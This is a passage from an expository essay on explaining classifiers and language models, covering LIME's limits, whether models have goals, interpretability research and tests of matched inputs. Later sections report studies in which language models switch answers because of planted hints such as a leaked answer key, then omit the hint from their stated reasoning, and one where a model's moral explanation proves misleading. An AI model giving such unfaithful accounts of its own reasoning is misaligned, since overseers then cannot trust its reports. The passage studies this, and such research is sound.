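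Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this result does not prove that the predictor uses the pattern. It could have an innocent cause, such as favourable and unfavourable reviews tending to put their verdicts in different places. But nothing in the design prevents the predictor from using the pattern, so readers cannot be sure from the highlight that the decision was made the way they imagine.

Even a faithful highlight can conceal the real cause of a decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is "disappointed" that it is so short. The selector classifies the review as negative because "Iran" often occurs in negative reviews, then passes only "disappointed" to the predictor. The highlight is faithful because the predictor used only that word, but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have changed the result.

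### What carries over to LIME

These highlights are not LIME explanations. LIME picks out words after the classifier has processed the text, so the classifier cannot use LIME's marks as a code. But with LIME too, readers may be wrong about how the words came to be marked.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a heat map, once reduced to a set of marked words, is closer to evidence collected after the decision, although a reader may take the words for a summary that the classifier made before deciding. In their view, there is no guarantee that this evidence would have been enough to produce the decision. A LIME user can check whether it is enough by submitting only the marked words, though this shows only which words can produce the label. In the two-word example, "not" by itself gets 0.4, which is below 0.5, so it is enough for the label "negative".

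Later work examines what else readers have to supply for themselves. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, draw on research into the everyday concepts that people use to explain behaviour. They describe a self-driving car that misreads a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h because there is debris on its camera. It drives too fast, hits a bump and crashes into a wall. A full explanation would include:

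- the causes of the car's representation of the world (the sign and the debris)
- the representation itself (a limit of 50)
- any external cause that affected the outcome but not the representation (the bump)
- a contrast case (the same drive with a clean camera)

Methods such as LIME identify the words or image patches that cause a model's representation. They do not show how the model represents those parts, and they often leave unclear what the input is being compared with. Suppose LIME marks the word "Mexican" in the positive review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" One reader may assume that the nationality matters and expect a different score for "Best Indian", while another may think the kind of food matters and expect a different score for "Best fish". LIME actually compares the review with versions that lack the word, averaging over many shortened versions, which is not the comparison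 either reader has in mind.

Submitting the "Indian" and "fish" versions to the classifier would test both assumptions. Jacovi and colleagues recommend this kind of back-and-forth questioning. They count an explanation as successful if the person's idea of the model does not conflict with the model's further behaviour. This standard is useful, but a false idea about the model's goals can meet it if nobody tries the inputs that would refute it.

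### The intentional stance

Whether a model has goals depends on what having a goal requires. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways to predict what a system will do. With the physical stance, an observer applies the laws of nature to the system's parts. With the design stance, the observer assumes that the system will work as designed. With the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. "Intentional" here covers beliefs and desires, not only intentions to act. A person playing against a chess computer does best with the intentional stance, since the program is too complex to trace.

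In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argues that a system really has beliefs if the intentional strategy reliably predicts much of its behaviour. He considers the objection that this would include a lectern, since we could correctly predict that it will stay put by saying it wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world. Dennett excludes the lectern because the strategy gives us no predictive power that we did not already have. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, adds that the explanation must unite behaviours that no single physical mechanism unites, as hunger unites the many different ways an animal seeks food.

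On this account, LIME provides little support for attributing a goal to a classifier. If the surrogate fits well, adding up its coefficients already predicts the classifier's outputs near the input, so attributing a goal improves the prediction no more than it does for the lectern. If the surrogate fits badly, it is a poor guide to the classifier's behaviour and cannot support a claim about goals either. A classifier that maps each input to one label also has little varied behaviour for a goal to explain. It always makes the same kind of response, and it doesn't switch to another kind if that response has no effect.

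MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They measure how much better than random guessing an observer can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal. In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse moves towards it 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8. The score is the average log probability of this prediction minus that of a random guess:

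(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum.

The measure also applies to classifiers, which helps anyone arguing that classifiers have goals. If the input determines the correct label, a two-class classifier that is right 80% of the time also scores 0.19 for the goal of giving the correct label. But calculating the score requires the correct labels, which LIME does not use, so LIME's coefficients do not help. Oddly, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge, a system that always does the opposite of what a goal requires scores as high as one that always achieves it.

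Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that such scores show only how well a formal model fits a system. The mouse's movements fit the goal of eating a particular piece of cheese, but they also fit the goals of eating any cheese and of no longer being hungry. Similarly, a spam filter's outputs may fit both "detect spam" and "match the labels people gave the training examples". Only inputs for which these goals require different labels could distinguish them, and LIME does not choose its samples to find such inputs.

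According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behaviour can in principle identify a goal, but only under the strong assumptions that the observer sees everything relevant and can design new environments, and that the agent pursues its goal optimally in all of them. A LIME user can design new inputs but usually has no reason to make the other assumptions.

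### Intention as a reason for acting

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention by an agent's reasons for acting. An agent intends an outcome of its action if a different action would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so if they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them.

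Suppose, using invented numbers, that Alice assigns a utility of 5 to growth and −1 to watering. Watering also wets the path, which she does not care about.

| Alice's choice | Value to Alice |
|---|---|
| Water the plants | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Do not water, growth guaranteed | 5 |
| Do not water, wet path guaranteed | 0 |

If growth were guaranteed, not watering would be at least as good as watering, so Alice intends the growth. Watering would still be better if only a wet path were guaranteed, so the wet path is a side effect. The full definition adds conditions for actions with several reasons and for outcomes that depend partly on chance.

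Applying this definition requires knowing what the agent believes and values. Ward and colleagues therefore also offer a behavioural test, in which an observer fixes the outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the test and the definition agree if the agent always chooses the best available policy, whatever the observer fixes, and changes policy only when it gains by doing so.

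They apply the test to CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. Researchers had trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course, so by this test it intended to get the coin.

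LIME changes a classifier's input, but not what the classifier's output brings about. Suppose a spam filter deletes any comment that scores above 0.5. To test whether the filter intends the deletion, an examiner would have to guarantee the deletion in some other way, such as having a moderator remove the comment regardless of its score, and then check whether the filter scores the same comment differently. The filter calculates the score from the comment alone, so the score would stay the same, and the examiner would find no intention to delete. LIME would instead remove the word "channel" from the comment, and the resulting drop in the score would show only that the score depends on that word.

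Ward and colleagues also prove that an intended outcome must lie on a causal path from the agent's decision to something the agent values. The filter's score leads to the deletion, but no coefficient shows that the deletion has any value for the filter. Stipulating that the filter values accuracy because its training rewarded accuracy would assume a goal instead of finding one in the explanation.

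The behavioural test is harder to apply to language models, because telling the model that an outcome is certain means giving it more text. Ward and colleagues tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Asked whether someone with a suspected heart attack should chew aspirin, GPT-4 told the person to call for emergency help. When the question added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the person to get medical help.

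In another case, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user how to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions until the added sentence named the explosive, or that the sentence changed how it balanced helpfulness against harm. Testing a spam filter by adding "this comment will be deleted anyway" to a comment would have the same problem, because the added words could themselves change the score.

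### When talk of goals predicts wrongly

A defender of everyday language can reply that saying a model is "looking for" something is just a convenient way to predict what it will do. Dennett's 1971 paper partly supports this reply. He calls the intentional stance a practical choice and says the predictions are the same whether we speak of a computer's beliefs or of its stored information. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, partly accepts the stance as a strategy for predicting language models, but warns against mistaking it for a description of what the models really are.

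If we attribute goals to a model in order to predict its behavior, the predictions have to be right. Dennett notes that the intentional stance assumes that a system is well designed and fails where the design is weak. This is a serious drawback for users of LIME, who are often looking for such weaknesses.

For example, if a spam filter is "looking for people who advertise their channels", replacing "channel" with "page" should make little difference to its score. If the filter has only learned a large weight for "channel", the score will drop. If we assume that the wolf classifier from the 2016 experiment looks for wolves, we predict the wrong label for a husky in snow. Assuming that it looks for snow gives the right prediction for that husky, but probably not for one on pale sand, since the classifier also responded to light backgrounds.

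Wrongly attributing a belief or goal to a model can mislead a reader about what the model will do. For example, saying that the translation system that always makes doctors male "believes that all doctors are men" correctly predicts that it will use a masculine form for the next doctor. But the description also suggests that the system would object to the sentence "Many doctors are women", which it would simply translate.

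### How to report a coefficient without implying a goal

The simplest way to avoid these mistakes is to state what changed, by how much, and compared with what. The table shows two sentences rewritten this way, using the two-word example and the earlier loan example.

| Wording that implies a goal | Wording that reports the result |
|---|---|
| "The model was looking for criticism and found it in 'not'." | "LIME's equal-weights fit gives 'not' a coefficient of −0.4. Deleting 'not' from 'not good' raises the probability of 'positive' from 0.2 to 0.9." |
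| "The model distrusted the applicant because of her low income." | "In LIME's samples, the mean approval probability for the applicant's income range was 0.13 lower than the mean for the other three ranges." |

The new version of the first sentence distinguishes the coefficient from the effect of deleting the word from this text. The second now includes the comparison, so readers are less likely to conclude that a higher income would count against the applicant. Verbs such as "tried", "wanted", "ignored" and "focused on" suggest that the model had a choice, so they are best avoided.

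Readers may like the plainer wording less, because people in the driving study gave high ratings to explanations that mentioned a purpose. But in the earlier experiments on predicting a model's output, a high rating did not indicate that an explanation had helped. A report can still mention a person's purpose, as in "the developers trained this classifier to detect spam".

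## Which further tests bear on understanding

LIME averages a classifier's outputs over thousands of altered inputs, so a reader can rarely answer a precise question from its coefficients. Someone who wants to know whether a higher income would help a particular loan applicant can raise the income and run the classifier again.

### Querying the classifier directly

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some popular attribution methods, which score each feature's contribution to a model's output, can be no better than guessing at such questions. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output for the input minus the average output over a reference set, called the baseline. A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function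 were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

A drawback of completeness is that it ties the scores to inputs far from the one being explained. Suppose three loan models use only income, and the five incomes below are equally common in the baseline. Because there is only one feature, a complete method must give an applicant who earns 40,000 a score equal to the model's output for 40,000 minus its mean output.

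| | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 | Mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| Model C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.1 |

Earning 10,000 more would help this applicant under model A, hurt them under model B and make no difference under model C, yet income has the same score in all three. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features, because each feature's function can be treated separately.

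Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any score and any behaviour close to the input, some model has both. They assume that the baseline includes values outside this neighbourhood and that the family of possible models is flexible enough, as moderately large neural networks are. A rule that uses only the scores to infer a model's behaviour near the input therefore cannot guarantee a better balance of correct and false alarms than random guessing.

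This is a worst-case result, and the scores might be more accurate on real networks than on the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment.

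The theorems do not cover local approximations of the model, such as LIME. LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, but no better than the other methods on images. The tested version drew its samples from a narrow normal distribution around the input, whereas the LIME package by default samples tabular data across the whole dataset. The good results are therefore evidence for LIME with narrow sampling, not for the package's default settings.

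As an alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly and querying the model repeatedly. Suppose a feature can move by up to δ, and the question is whether the output changes by at least ε anywhere in that range. If the output never changes faster than L times the input, a model that is sensitive to the feature must give a different output over a whole stretch of the range. The chance that at least one of n random queries lands in that stretch is:

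1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five queries detect a sensitive model 92% of the time and never wrongly flag an insensitive one. The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features can act together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries.

In the two-word example, the exact question is whether "not" reverses the effect of "good". Four queries answer it:

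[f("not good") − f("not")] − [f("good") − f(empty)]

The interaction between "not" and "good" is the effect of "good" after "not" minus its effect alone. It is −0.2 − 0.4 = −0.6 for the classifier in the worked example, 0 for the word counter and +0.6 for the backwards classifier, although LIME's equal-weights fit gives all three the same coefficients. Those coefficients are Banzhaf values, which equal Shapley values when there are only two parts, so SHAP also gives all three classifiers the same values if its baseline is the empty text. LIME collects the four outputs needed to calculate the interaction but averages them before showing the reader anything.

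Four queries would also be enough to test two words in a ten-word text if the other eight words stayed in place, but the result would hold only for that text.

### Matched pairs

To find out whether a model handles negation in general, an examiner needs many such comparisons, with correct answers. Linguists use minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in a single feature. According to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), researchers began using them systematically on language models in 2018, to test grammar such as subject-verb agreement. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. BLiMP, a collection from 2020, contains 67,000 pairs.

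A test that uses pairs of sentences with opposite labels should count a pair as correct only if the classifier labels both sentences correctly. For example, a classifier that ignores "not" gives "The film was good" and "The film was not good" the same label, so it gets one of them right. Over many such pairs, it would score 50% on sentences but 0% on pairs. Random guessing would score 50% on sentences and 25% on pairs.

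A pair of sentences is a useful test only if the two differ in nothing that matters besides the intended contrast. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian collection, describes how others have checked this with people, for instance by asking linguistics students. Length is a common problem, because a model may give a shorter sentence a higher probability whatever its grammar. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests words such as "ever", which normally need a negative context, by comparing pairs that drop the negative word with pairs that swap it for another word of the same length. The difference in length did not seem to distort the results for current language models, but it had more effect on older models that count word sequences.

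In other matched pairs, the change should make no difference. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 language models 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of misleading hint. One hint said a professor favoured a particular answer, and another pointed to a leaked answer key. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 of the 35,856 runs that included one (29%).

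A model whose answers depended only on the subject would have ignored the hints. The result shows that a model can answer the plain question correctly but change its answer when given a hint, which a reader couldn't tell from the original answer or a list of the words important to it. It doesn't show that the models knew nothing about the subject, since a student who half remembers the answer might also defer to a professor.

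### Data without the usual cues

An examiner can also change a whole test set so that a suspected cue is missing or no longer predicts the label. For the wolf classifier, the new test set could show wolves on grass and huskies in snow. A large drop in accuracy would suggest that the classifier relies on the background.

Removing a cue usually also alters something else. If an examiner paints over a hospital tag on an X-ray and the model's performance drops, painting over an equally large patch elsewhere would show how much of the drop is due to the paint. Passing the test shows only that the model does not rely on the cue the examiner thought to remove.

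Memorised examples are another kind of shortcut, and researchers can rule them out by keeping part of the data away from the model. Beckmann and Queloz describe a 2023 test of Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone, without seeing a board or the rules. The researchers withheld all games that opened with the move C5, about a quarter of the possible games. The model still produced legal moves in those games, so it was not just repeating sequences it had seen. (The test concerned legal moves, not good ones.)

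*Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) tests models on pairs of sentences that differ only in the verb, where only one verb fits. Models trained on one collection of texts, such as speech addressed to children, did well on pairs made from that collection but not on pairs made from another. The paper takes this as a sign that the models had really learned the verb patterns of their own collection. The same result is evidence against the claim that a model understands verbs in general.

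### Evidence from inside the model

All these tests treat the model as a black box, but the structural account of understanding also requires evidence from inside it. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. They place LIME in a different line of research, on why a model made one decision rather than how it solves a whole class of problems.

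*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes explanations that only match a model's outputs from those that also match its intermediate steps. LIME's surrogate computes its output directly from the words, so it has no intermediate steps to compare with the model's.

Beckmann and Queloz use findings of this kind to argue that language models can have three kinds of understanding. One is conceptual understanding, which they say a model has if it connects many descriptions of one thing through a single internal feature. (A "feature" here is a pattern of activity inside the network, not a part of the input.) Researchers found such a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to mentions of it in several languages, and reached its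 highest levels only for that bridge. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

State-of-the-world understanding means keeping track of facts, including facts that change. Othello-GPT is again the example. Researchers trained probes, which are small separate models, to classify each of the 64 squares as empty, black or white from the network's internal activity, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. Later researchers found that much simpler probes were almost perfect when they classified squares as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. When researchers altered this internal board, the model produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. The model therefore used its internal board to choose moves, although it seemed to rely on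 it less towards the end of a game.

Principled understanding means having a rule that connects many facts. In the example, a small network learned to add numbers modulo 113, which means that the count returns to 0 after 112, as hours do on a clock. Thus 55 + 71 = 126, which becomes 13. At first the network memorised the sums in its training data and failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers then found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles on a circle. To add a and b, it combines the two rotations and checks how close each candidate answer c comes to the result:

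score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Each k stands for a circle on which the numbers go round k times as fast. One circle is not precise enough, because neighbouring numbers get nearly the same score. The table shows how adding a second circle helps, using k = 1 and k = 20 as examples.

| Candidate answer to 55 + 71 | k = 1 | k = 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
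| 30 | 0.59 | 0.998 | 1.58 |

The slow circle barely separates 13 from 14, and the fast one barely separates 13 from 30, but together they clearly favour 13. The actual network used five circles.

This example comes closest of the three to what the structural account requires. The network has a general method that explains why it succeeds on new sums, which a table of memorised sums would lack. But the network is tiny and has only one task. Researchers have found related methods for ordinary addition in large language models, though this is still far from showing how such a model handles medicine or film reviews.

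### When several internal accounts fit

Different classifiers can share one LIME explanation, but a single network can also have several explanations of how it works internally. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a very small network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking whether at least one input is 1 but not both, or by checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

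The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to search exhaustively. They found 85 parts of it that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per part. They also started with two candidate methods for computing XOR and looked for places in the network that behaved as each method required. Both methods passed the standard test perfectly, and together they had 159 possible locations.

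The ambiguity increased with the size of the network. As the two hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training on several tasks at once reduced the number but did not eliminate the ambiguity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that worked equally well.

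Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy networks and that the problem may be smaller in language models, though they say someone would have to show this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has only one true underlying explanation. Both could be right, since a true explanation may exist even if current tests cannot identify it.

Several accounts of how a network works may fit the same evidence, and how much that matters depends on the claim. If all of them describe a network that calculates its sums instead of looking them up, an examiner can report this without knowing exactly which units do the calculating. If some describe a general rule and others a collection of shortcuts, the evidence does not yet support a claim of principled understanding.

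Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, called for stricter rules. They start from the warning that every finding depends on how researchers measured it, and add five principles:

- Treat the choice of what to study, such as a neuron, a feature or a circuit, as a hypothesis.
- Distinguish information that is present in the network from information that the network uses.
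- Distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does.
- Work out how the parts depend on one another.
- Check which findings hold in other conditions and other networks, and revise the original hypothesis if necessary.

The Othello findings are strong on the second principle, because altering the model's internal board changed its moves. The bridge feature evidence is weaker on the third. Forcing the feature to ten times its maximum shows that it can influence the output, but that level never occurs in normal use, so the experiment provides little evidence about what the feature usually does. Removing components can also mislead. Hu and colleagues point out that when researchers disable some components of a language model, later ones partly compensate, so an important component may appear to have little effect.

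### Explanations that language models write themselves

A language model can also explain its own answers in words. A good explanation of the subject, such as why a drug lowers blood pressure, answers a why-question and so counts as evidence of understanding on the ability account. The model's explanation of how it reached the answer is less reliable. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives three reasons for doubt: the model has no access to the process that produced its answer, asking for an explanation may change the answer, and the explanation may be invented or written to please the user.

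Researchers can test such accounts by adding a cue that changes the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. One experiment in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) used a black square to mark the correct answer in several easy examples, then to mark an option that could be wrong in the real question. Young used the six hints described above, from a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, and also cites that study's results. The table shows how often the models failed to mention a cue that had changed their answer. Most of these models are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.

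| Cue | Model | Cue omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Black square, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (not a reasoning model) | 97% |
| | Qwen | 83% |
| | DeepSeek | 75% |
| | Gemini | 65% |
| Six hints, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 61% |
| Six hints, 2026 | Twelve models with public weights | 10% to 60% |

The rates vary too much between models and cues to support a general figure. They also depend on what counts as a mention. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

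Which text a person reads also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model followed a hint to a wrong answer. In 55.4% of them, the working contained words connected with the hint but the final answer did not. In another 11.8%, neither did. Someone who read only the final answers would have missed the hint in about two thirds of the cases. These figures come from a simple keyword search, which misses paraphrases and can count words such as "pattern" or "source" that appear for other reasons. Even a relevant match shows only that the text refers to the hint, not that it admits relying on it.

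Despite these omissions, self-written explanations do help with prediction. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of cases that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age. Other language models had to predict the answer to the second case from the answer to the first, with and without the explanation. The measure of success is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

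(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, for example, the result would be 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The actual results ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's explanations of its own answers helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the second case wrong. In one moral dilemma, a self-driving car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. Its explanation had looked reasonable, and only the second case showed that it was misleading.

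*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also help people predict a model's answers to changed questions, though how much they helped depended on how the researchers changed the questions.

Examiners can more easily check a model's explanation of its own answer if they ask it for a small edit to the input that would change that answer. They then submit the edited text in a new conversation. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) explains that the earlier answer could otherwise influence the new one. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tried this with ten models on film reviews and on pairs of sentences where one may follow from the other. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. When the models were told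 to identify the key evidence before editing, their edits more closely matched the evidence that people had marked, but changed the answer less often.

These tests measure how well a model describes its own behaviour. A poor result is only weak evidence that the model doesn't understand the subject, since people can recognise a face or a grammatical mistake without being able to say how.

### A procedure for reaching a verdict

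1. State the ability. "The classifier understands negation" is too vague to test, but "the classifier gives English film reviews the right label when they contain negated praise" is not. If the claim is about how the model works inside, name the mechanism. (On Searle's view, no test of what a program does could settle the matter.)

2. List the rival hypotheses that predict the same explanation. For "not good", LIME could give "not" a negative coefficient and "good" a positive one for a classifier that counts words, for one that has memorised common phrases, and for one that reverses praise after any negative word.

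3. Find inputs on which the rivals disagree, and run the classifier on them. The table shows the label that each hypothesis predicts.

| Text | Correct label | Counts words | Memorised phrases | Reverses after any negative word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| "not good" | negative | negative | negative | negative |
| "hardly what I would call good" | negative | positive | positive | negative |
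| "not only good but moving" | positive | negative | positive | negative |

4. Report which inputs the test covered, including their source, length and number, along with the mistakes.

The first two texts in the table cannot separate any of the hypotheses, whereas the last two separate all of them, although a real test would need many examples of each type. If the hypotheses differ only in the steps they attribute to the network, the examiner has to intervene inside it instead.

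The number of examples limits how strong the verdict can be. A classifier that is wrong about 6% of pairs still has roughly a 5% chance of getting 50 random pairs right, so a perfect score on 50 pairs does not rule out that error rate. It takes about 300 pairs to make a perfect score that unlikely for a classifier with a 1% error rate. Both error rates apply only to pairs from the same source as the test pairs.

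A verdict might read as follows (the numbers are invented): "We tested 300 pairs of sentences from English film reviews, each 2 to 15 words long. The classifier labelled both sentences correctly in 291 pairs, including 95 of the 100 pairs with negative phrases that were absent from its training data. We did not test irony, longer reviews or other languages."
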